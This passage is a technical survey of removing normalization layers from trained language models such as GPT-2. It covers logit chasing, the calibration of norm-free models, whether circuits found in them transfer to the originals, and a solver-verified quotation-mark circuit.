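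*Pangu Light* (2025) removes some of the normalization from trained RMSNorm language models to make them faster. The Pangu models use sandwich normalization, which normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. *Pangu Light* replaces only the output normalization with a constant for each coordinate and merges the constants into the preceding weights. It argues that the output normalizations mainly stabilize the early and middle stages of training and matter less afterwards. The input normalizations stay in place, and their divisions cause most of the trouble in circuit analysis.

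Linear replacements for LayerNorm predate their use in interpretability. To run transformers on encrypted data, where division is hard to compute, *THE-X* (2022) replaced each LayerNorm with a learned gain and bias trained to imitate the original layer's output. It found this sufficient where the values were small, but warned that errors tend to accumulate in models with many layers, and that attention scores could grow without limit once nothing normalized their inputs. Heimersheim and Baroni et al. later faced much the same two problems.

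In a larger model that uses RMSNorm, the change from LayerNorm would probably be the smallest difficulty. Folding already turns GPT-2's LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the model's output, so these methods would remove the same division. Very large activations are a more serious concern, because the longest vector measured in Llama 3 8B exceeded the average length by an even larger factor than the longest in GPT-2 XL. Models that also normalize their queries and keys, or each layer's output, have more divisions to remove. Finding suitable fine-tuning data could also be a problem, because the failures on The Pile suggest that the data should cover every kind of text the model will later process, and the developers of many open-weight models haven't released their training data.

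## The final normalization and the size of the logits

Kanavalau and colleagues keep the normalization before the unembedding by default because that version of the gated method was the most stable across training runs. An inner normalization feeds an attention layer or an MLP, which adds its output to the residual stream, where later layers can still correct it. The final normalization feeds only the unembedding. Without this normalization, doubling the length of the final vector doubles every logit.

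A model that keeps only the final normalization is still much easier to split into paths. Once the attention patterns are fixed, each path through attention heads is a fixed product of matrices, and all paths that end at the same position are divided by the same number. Their relative sizes therefore no longer depend on any normalization scale, although removing one path still changes the divisor for the others.

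### How the loss acts on the vector's length

Let $r$ be the final residual vector at one position, with its mean subtracted, and let $y$ be the correct next token. The training loss is the cross-entropy $\ell = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. Kanavalau and colleagues study how this loss changes when $r$ gets slightly longer without turning. The dot product $r\cdot\nabla_r\ell$ measures that change. (The derivations ignore $\epsilon$ and the constant bias.)

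With the final normalization in place, multiplying $r$ by a positive number $a$ leaves the logits unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\ell(ar)\Big|_{a=1} = r\cdot\nabla_r\ell = 0$$

so training gains nothing by making the vector longer. This holds for any differentiable loss. It is the same zero slope along the stream that makes attribution patching inaccurate for whole residual vectors.

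Now replace the scale with a constant. The logits $z$ grow in proportion to $r$, so the slope along $r$ equals the slope along $z$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct token, which gives

$$r\cdot\nabla_r\ell = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

This is the model's average logit, weighted by its own probabilities, minus the correct token's logit. If the correct token's logit exceeds the next highest by a margin $m > 0$, every other logit is at most $z_y - m$, and the slope is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$. A negative slope means that a longer vector lowers the loss. The slope approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite length minimizes the loss for such a token. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth logit chasing.

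Suppose three tokens have logits of (2, 1, 0), and doubling the vector's length turns them into (4, 2, 0). The last column of the table gives $z_y - \sum_i p_i z_i$ at the original length, which is positive if making the vector slightly longer would lower the loss.

| Correct token | Loss at (2, 1, 0) | Loss at (4, 2, 0) | Push towards a longer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.14 | +0.42 |
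| Second | 1.41 | 2.14 | −0.58 |
| Third | 2.41 | 4.14 | −1.58 |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss if the model's first choice is correct and raises it otherwise. The original probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If they match how often each token comes next, the three pushes on the size of the logits average to exactly zero, and doubling the logits raises the average loss by 0.16. Cross-entropy therefore keeps falling as the logits grow only on tokens that the model can reliably get right. Where the next token is inherently uncertain, the loss from wrong predictions counteracts this growth. The result about logit chasing covers only tokens where the correct token already has the highest logit, so on its own it doesn't imply that a model will become overconfident on average.

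### A penalty in place of the layer

The fixed-target penalty from the last section can take over part of the final layer's role. For a token with scale $\sigma$ and a target $s$, it adds $\lambda(\sigma - s)^2$ to the loss. Its slope along $r$ is

$$r\cdot\nabla_r\,\lambda(\sigma-s)^2 = 2\lambda\,\sigma\,(\sigma-s)$$

This is positive when the vector is too long and negative when it is too short, so a small gradient step moves the length towards the target. The length settles where the penalty's slope equals the push from cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a target of 10 and a push of 0.42, that happens at a scale of about 10.2, only 2 percent above the target.

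All three results describe a small step taken directly on the vector. Training instead changes the weights that produce the vector, for all tokens at once, so the results show which way training pushes but not how far the logits will move.

The penalty also acts only during training, while a final normalization still limits the logits when the finished model runs. Every vector it outputs has length $\sqrt d$ (after folding), so for any input, a token's logit can't exceed $\sqrt d$ times the length of its folded unembedding vector. Without that layer, nothing limits the logits on text unlike the training data, which is how the norm-free GPT-2 XL could reach losses in the millions.

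Even with normalization, the logits can grow during training, because the unembedding vectors can get longer. Google's Gemma 2 also limits the logits by replacing each final logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which lowers a logit of 10 to 9.6 and a logit of 60 to 28.9. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) tracked the logits of a Gemma-style model with about a billion parameters, trained without this cap. They grew mainly by an amount shared across the whole vocabulary, which doesn't change the softmax output. Larger logits therefore don't always mean more confident predictions, and one has to subtract the average logit to detect a change in confidence.

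### Small models trained with and without a final normalization

Kanavalau and colleagues tested the effect of the final normalization layer in TinyStories models with 8 blocks, trained on roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens. After the first 5 percent of training, a gate gradually removed the normalization layers selected for each experiment.

The table gives the validation loss, averaged over six random seeds. Both versions with normalization removed used the penalty.

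| Parameters | Ordinary model | Final layer kept | All normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

Most of the increase in loss comes from removing the inner normalization layers. Removing the final one as well adds at most 0.008, and nothing measurable at 9 million parameters. The 9-million comparison slightly favors the fully norm-free model, because its average leaves out the failed run. The version that kept its final normalization needed no exclusions, and at 30 million parameters its losses varied less between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.001, against 0.004). So with the penalty on, the final normalization seems to matter more for reliability than for average loss.

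Without the penalty, removing the final normalization made the logits grow rapidly. Gradient sizes throughout the network also changed, and they fell into two groups according to whether a model had a final normalization. Inner normalizations mattered much less. The experiment could separate the two effects because one version removed only the final normalization. Turning on the penalty strongly suppressed the logit growth and largely closed the gap between the two groups' gradient sizes. This is good evidence that the final normalization controls the size of the logits during training, and that a fixed target can do the same.

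The growth was probably larger in this setup than it would be elsewhere, partly because the models trained without weight decay, which normally discourages large weights. The children's stories they trained on are also predictable, so the correct token often has the highest logit and training rarely favours shorter vectors. Kanavalau and colleagues measured the length of the whole logit vector, which includes any shift shared by all the logits. Their curves therefore don't show how much of the growth made the predictions more confident.

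### Overconfidence in norm-free GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured confidence directly. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the norm-free model. They also computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, which was 0.034 in the norm-free model.

Their preprint reports the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a 95 percent interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The 0.0019 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, fine-tuning the model and removing its normalization together raised the error by a factor of about 1.8, rather than the 18 implied by the printed value.

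For GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues compare the norm-free model only with the original, so fine-tuning alone may explain part of the change. Their results for GPT-2 XL include the fine-tuned control. The last column below is the loss minus the entropy. The two are equal on average if a model's probabilities are accurate. A loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Calibration error | Loss minus entropy |
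|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 | 0.146 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 | 0.182 |
| Norm-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 | 0.187 |

Baroni and colleagues write that all their norm-free models are significantly overconfident compared with their counterparts with normalization. This is only weakly true of GPT-2 XL, where the norm-free model is more confident than the original but less confident than the control. Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the increase in the last column, though removing normalization did worsen the calibration error by 0.003. We therefore shouldn't treat the large effect in GPT-2 Medium as typical of norm-free models.

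### What might cause it

One possible explanation is the loss of the entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues showed work through the final scale. The ablations described earlier suggest that this loss could account for the whole difference in entropy between the control and the norm-free model in GPT-2 Small, but only about a quarter of the drop in GPT-2 Medium.

In a blog post about the work, Baroni and colleagues write that GPT-2 XL's top entropy neurons make the model more confident, with an effect about a tenth as strong as that of GPT-2 Small's. The preprint's description of the same ablation implies the opposite. If the blog post is right, disabling these neurons should make the model slightly less confident. The norm-free GPT-2 XL is less confident than its control, but this is weak evidence until someone settles which description is right.

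Logit chasing could also explain the overconfidence. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used has no fixed target, so the scale of all tokens can grow together. GPT-2 Medium trained for 312 steps without its final normalization, at a learning rate that started at 0.0006 and never fell below 0.0003. GPT-2 XL trained for only 78 such steps, at a learning rate of at most 0.0001. If the logits drifted upwards during these steps, they could have drifted much further in GPT-2 Medium, where the overconfidence is also much larger.

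The entropy-neuron explanation fits this pattern equally well, since those neurons matter less in GPT-2 XL. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because the fine-tuning runs used at most a few hundred million tokens of ordinary web text, which gave the models little chance to memorize it. Wrong predictions should then have pushed the logits back down before the models became very overconfident on that kind of text. They could still be overconfident on other text, such as The Pile, where they are wrong more often. Plotting the average final scale during fine-tuning would show whether it drifted.

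Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention layers and MLPs now receive inputs that vary more in size, which could interfere with whatever those layers contribute to calibration. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) provide some independent evidence that such contributions exist. In *Calibration Across Layers*, they tracked calibration through the layers of several open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They found a distinct phase in the upper layers in which the models' confidence is corrected, so the last layer isn't solely responsible for calibration.

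Disturbed inputs could also explain why the norm-free GPT-2 Small still predicted worse than the control after Baroni and colleagues ablated the control's entropy neurons. But nobody seems to have measured this disturbance in a norm-free model, and the penalty on uneven scales should have reduced it.

These explanations don't exclude one another, and the slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as a question for follow-up work. Measuring the calibration of the gated GPT-2 models could help to answer it, as Kanavalau and colleagues evaluated only their losses. In the version that keeps its final normalization layer, entropy neurons can still act and there is no incentive for logit chasing. If this version is as overconfident as the staged models, the cause must lie inside the blocks or in fine-tuning itself. The fully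 norm-free version has no working entropy neurons, but its fixed target restrains the logits. If it is well calibrated, that would point to logit chasing as the cause of the staged models' overconfidence.

A simpler check is to divide all of a norm-free model's logits by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out text. If the logits are merely too large everywhere, this should repair the calibration and lower the loss somewhat. A single constant can't replace neurons that lowered confidence on particular tokens, such as those in repeated text. The division doesn't interfere with circuit analysis, because the constant folds into the unembedding and the sum over paths stays exact.

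## Using norm-free models to study the originals

Heimersheim removed GPT-2's normalization mainly to get a model worth studying in its own right. Interpretability researchers practice on GPT-2, so a slightly worse model that is easier to analyze could replace it, even if the two work differently inside. A norm-free model would be more valuable as a stand-in for the original. Researchers could then remove the normalization from a deployed model, find circuits in the result, and conclude that the deployed model has them too. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim leaves open whether this would work for a model like GPT-4, because that depends on how similar the two models' internals remain.

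### What a successful removal proves

The argument that normalization does little at inference rests on how little further training a model needs to do without it. Baroni and colleagues' runs needed only 0.3 to 1 percent as much data as the original training, and the loss barely rose. If the original model had used the normalization scale for a complex computation, a few hundred steps would hardly have been enough to rebuild that computation from other parts.

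This is a reasonable argument against elaborate uses of the scale, but it is weaker against simple ones, which a model can replace quickly or lose without much damage. Entropy neurons, for example, stop working in the norm-free GPT-2 Medium, but disabling the top three in the original changes its loss by only 0.1 percent, so nobody would have discovered them by removing normalization and checking the average loss. Similarly, a mechanism that lowers the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand contributes 0.005 to the average, which is less than the difference between two removal methods.

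Fine-tuning can also restore a behaviour through a different mechanism. Somani replaced attention heads in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with short programs, then fine-tuned the whole model until it performed its tasks again, but the model had learned to work around the programs. In one run, the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero if they are identical, was only 0.0000074, yet the model still didn't depend on the program. The experiment replaced heads and not normalization, but it shows that a model can recover its behaviour almost perfectly with a changed mechanism.

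In a GPT-2-sized model, Somani found that most of the alternative route was already present. Before any attempt to install programs, deleting two heads from a circuit for closing quotation marks left the model's answer correct on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so fine-tuning only had to fix the other 24. If normalization is similar, the original GPT-2 may use the scale and also contain a backup that works without it. Removing normalization would then take little fine-tuning, even though the original uses it.

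### How the published claim changed

Baroni and colleagues worded their conclusion more cautiously over time. In the July 2025 preprint, they concluded from the small increase in loss that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, in the abstract of the workshop version, they claimed only that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in language modeling". The 2026 conference abstract, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits this claim to "these models", and the word "Small" is new to the title.

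The September change matters most for circuit analysis. The July sentence is about what normalization does, while the later ones are about what good performance requires, which is all a removal experiment can measure. The July wording was also hard to reconcile with the preprint's results, which included entropy neurons that had stopped working and a gap in loss that longer training didn't close.

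### Evidence that the internals stay similar

Heimersheim expected the norm-free model to resemble the original in many ways, because the fine-tuning was so short, but to differ in some, because the loss and the lengths of the residual vectors had changed. Heimersheim wrote in 2024 that nobody knows whether findings would transfer to the original, though the successful transfer of other interpretability techniques suggests that they might. Baroni and colleagues also describe the internals as similar and advise caution.

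The most detailed evidence that norm-free models resemble the originals concerns the entropy neurons. The same neurons are still present in every norm-free GPT-2 model, although a reader of Heimersheim's blog post had expected them to disappear after enough training without normalization. They kept their weights but lost their function, so matching weights can make two models look more alike than they are.

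Baroni and colleagues also applied attribution patching to the residual stream on the indirect-object-identification task, and the results were very similar across layers in the original, control and norm-free versions of GPT-2 Small. This suggests that information about the names passes through the same positions at similar depths in all three models. This evidence is coarse because it doesn't show which heads move the information, and attribution patching is least reliable for whole residual vectors.

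The known differences suggest which circuits are least likely to transfer. The norm-free models have a first-token vector of ordinary length, somewhat fewer attention sinks, and different confidence. A circuit that uses the first token as a default, or that lowers confidence in repeated text, may look different or be missing. A circuit that copies a name between ordinary positions has a better chance of transferring, but this is an untested guess.

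### How to test whether a circuit transfers

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each head and neuron in the norm-free model has an obvious counterpart in the original. This makes the two models easier to compare than two trained separately. A researcher could find a circuit in the norm-free model, ablate the same components one at a time in the original, and see whether the effects match. The researcher should recompute the original's normalization scales for each ablation to learn how that model behaves with its normalization working.

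The researcher could then test the circuit in the original model by replacing all activations outside it with their averages. If performance collapses, the circuit may be incomplete, but the replacements could also have changed the normalization scales so much that the remaining heads receive inputs of the wrong size. Repeating the run with scales cached from the unmodified model would help distinguish these explanations.

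Both tests also need the fine-tuned control, because fine-tuning alone can change a circuit. Suppose the heads' effects in the original and the control have a correlation of 0.95. A correlation of 0.93 between the original and the norm-free model would then mean that removing normalization changed little, but at 0.6 the norm-free model would be a poor guide to the original.

Researchers also need to search for the circuit in the original model and look for components that the norm-free circuit lacks. A component that acts only through the scale can't appear in a norm-free circuit, so an analysis that starts from that circuit would miss it. Baroni and colleagues did this search for entropy neurons, which they already knew to look for, but not for a whole circuit.

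Another reader of the blog post suggested training the norm-free model to match the original's full output probabilities instead of just predicting the text. This would probably keep the two models' behaviour, including their confidence, more similar. It wouldn't guarantee that they use the same circuits, as Somani's bypassed programs show.

### A circuit that a solver can check

In 2024, Heimersheim mentioned two unfinished projects, by Giglemiani and Janiak, that were already using the norm-free GPT-2 Small. One attraction is that researchers could learn more from the weights alone. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that a connection between two sparse autoencoder features that doesn't pass through attention becomes at most a linear map followed by a ReLU. The strength of the linear part is the same for every prompt, whereas in the original it varies with each token's scale. In July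 2025, Baroni and colleagues still left it to future work to test whether removing normalization helps methods for finding circuits of such features.

Somani took circuit analysis in norm-free models further, using a specially built model instead of the released ones. Somani aimed to prove statements about a circuit with a solver, a program that either proves a mathematical claim or returns a counterexample. Solvers work well on straight-line functions but poorly on square roots and products of unknowns. Somani therefore trained a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax attention and a LeakyReLU activation, which consists of two straight lines, and then removed its normalization. This added 0.0087 to the loss. The norm-free model's loss was 0.072 higher than that of a GPT-2 baseline that Somani trained in the same way, mostly because of sparsemax.

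Without a final normalization, the logit of token $t$ is $u_t\cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual vector. Suppose the circuit should choose token $y$, and let $m_t$ be its lead over another candidate $t$. If every coordinate of $r$ may change by up to $\epsilon$ (here a size of perturbation, not the small constant in LayerNorm), the lead can shrink by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two unembedding vectors. The choice is therefore safe against all such changes exactly when

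$$m_t > \epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1 \quad\text{for every } t\neq y$$

For example, if $u_y - u_t = (2, -1, 1)$ and the lead is 0.8, the choice cannot change for any $\epsilon$ below $0.8/4 = 0.2$. Changing $r$ by $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$ reduces the lead to zero.

Removing the final normalization isn't always necessary for this test. With RMSNorm and no bias, dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the same condition applies. With LayerNorm, the folded bias gets in the way, because $y$ beats $t$ only if

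$$(u_y-u_t)\cdot r + (b_y-b_t)\,\sigma(r) > 0$$

and this depends on the scale. Removing the inner normalizations has a separate benefit, since it lets the solver calculate the circuit's logits as exact fractions, without square roots.

Somani had also tried a piecewise-linear replacement for normalization called BandNorm. In one small model with BandNorm, the solver couldn't settle the robustness question for half of the inputs, but it settled the question for all of them in a norm-free version.

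### The three-edge quote circuit

The circuit decides whether the next quotation mark should be single or double, to match the one that opened the quotation. Somani first searched for it in the norm-free model by deleting connections. In two early rounds, the selected circuit was right on all 256 new prompts, but in the last and largest round, the selected circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt of 512. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit that kept all 144 attention heads got every prompt right. Removing normalization didn't make small, exact circuits easy to find.

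Somani then built a circuit by replacing the attention patterns of two heads with programs that use only token identities and positions, and training only those heads' value and output matrices. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 11 in layer 7, and from that head to the logits.

The solver proved four things about this circuit on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, half of them for each kind of quotation mark:

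- It chooses the correct mark on every prompt.
- Its choice doesn't change with content that is irrelevant to the task.
- Deleting any one connection makes it wrong on 640 prompts.
- Its choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual vector. The least robust prompt tolerates about 0.015.

The proof is about a modified version of GPT-2 with a different attention function and MLP activation, no normalization, and a program in place of a learned attention pattern. Somani explicitly doesn't claim that the original head implements the program or that the unmodified model contains a three-connection circuit. The proof covers only the choice between two tokens on the listed prompts, and the solver found an input outside that set on which the circuit fails. The circuit can do the task alone, but the full model also keeps a backup route.

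The attention patterns were a bigger obstacle than normalization at this scale. Even without normalization, the query-key products in a 768-dimensional model were too complex for the solver, so Somani had to replace them with programs.

### Models that never had LayerNorm

A model trained without normalization from the start has no original to compare it with, so the question of transfer does not arise. Noa Nabeshima trained a small language model this way in 2024. According to PyPI's *TinyModel* page, it has four layers and 44 million parameters, was trained on simple children's stories, and comes with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Apart from its ReLU activations, attention is its only source of nonlinearity. The model is convenient for testing methods, but it writes only children's stories, so it has a much narrower range of behaviour to explain than GPT-2.

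Larger models are harder to train this way. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) reports attention scores as high as 40,000 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 during training without LayerNorm. At that size, a difference of 0.1 percent between two scores gives practically all the attention to the higher one. Normalizing only the inputs to the queries and keys kept training stable, but the final loss was 3.21 to 3.23, compared with 3.03 to 3.06 for an ordinary pre-norm model. The staged removal raised GPT-2 Small's loss on the same dataset by 0.067, less than half that gap, so removing normalization after training seems to increase loss less, although the training setups differ.

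The query-key design still has an advantage for circuit analysis because its normalization affects only the attention patterns, which analysts already hold fixed when they split a model into paths. If the model also has no final normalization, the sum over paths contains no normalization scale factor.

Other researchers replace the division with DynamicTanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, or with a later variant called Derf. For each coordinate, these compute

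$$\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma_i\,\text{erf}(\alpha x_i+s)+\beta_i$$

where $\alpha$ and $s$ are learned numbers and erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve. Neither needs a mean or a scale for each token. Baroni and colleagues count DynamicTanh as further evidence that language models can work without LayerNorm, but they point out that it remains a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

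These functions may be even harder to handle in circuit analysis than LayerNorm. After folding, LayerNorm preserves the vector's direction because it divides every coordinate by the same number. DynamicTanh shrinks large coordinates by a greater factor than small ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and no gain or bias, it turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.96, 0.76)$, a rotation of about 12 degrees. To cache its effect, an analyst would need a separate ratio for each coordinate, or 768 numbers per token instead of one in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small. Kanavalau and colleagues likewise contrast DynamicTanh with their gated method, which ends in a linear map.
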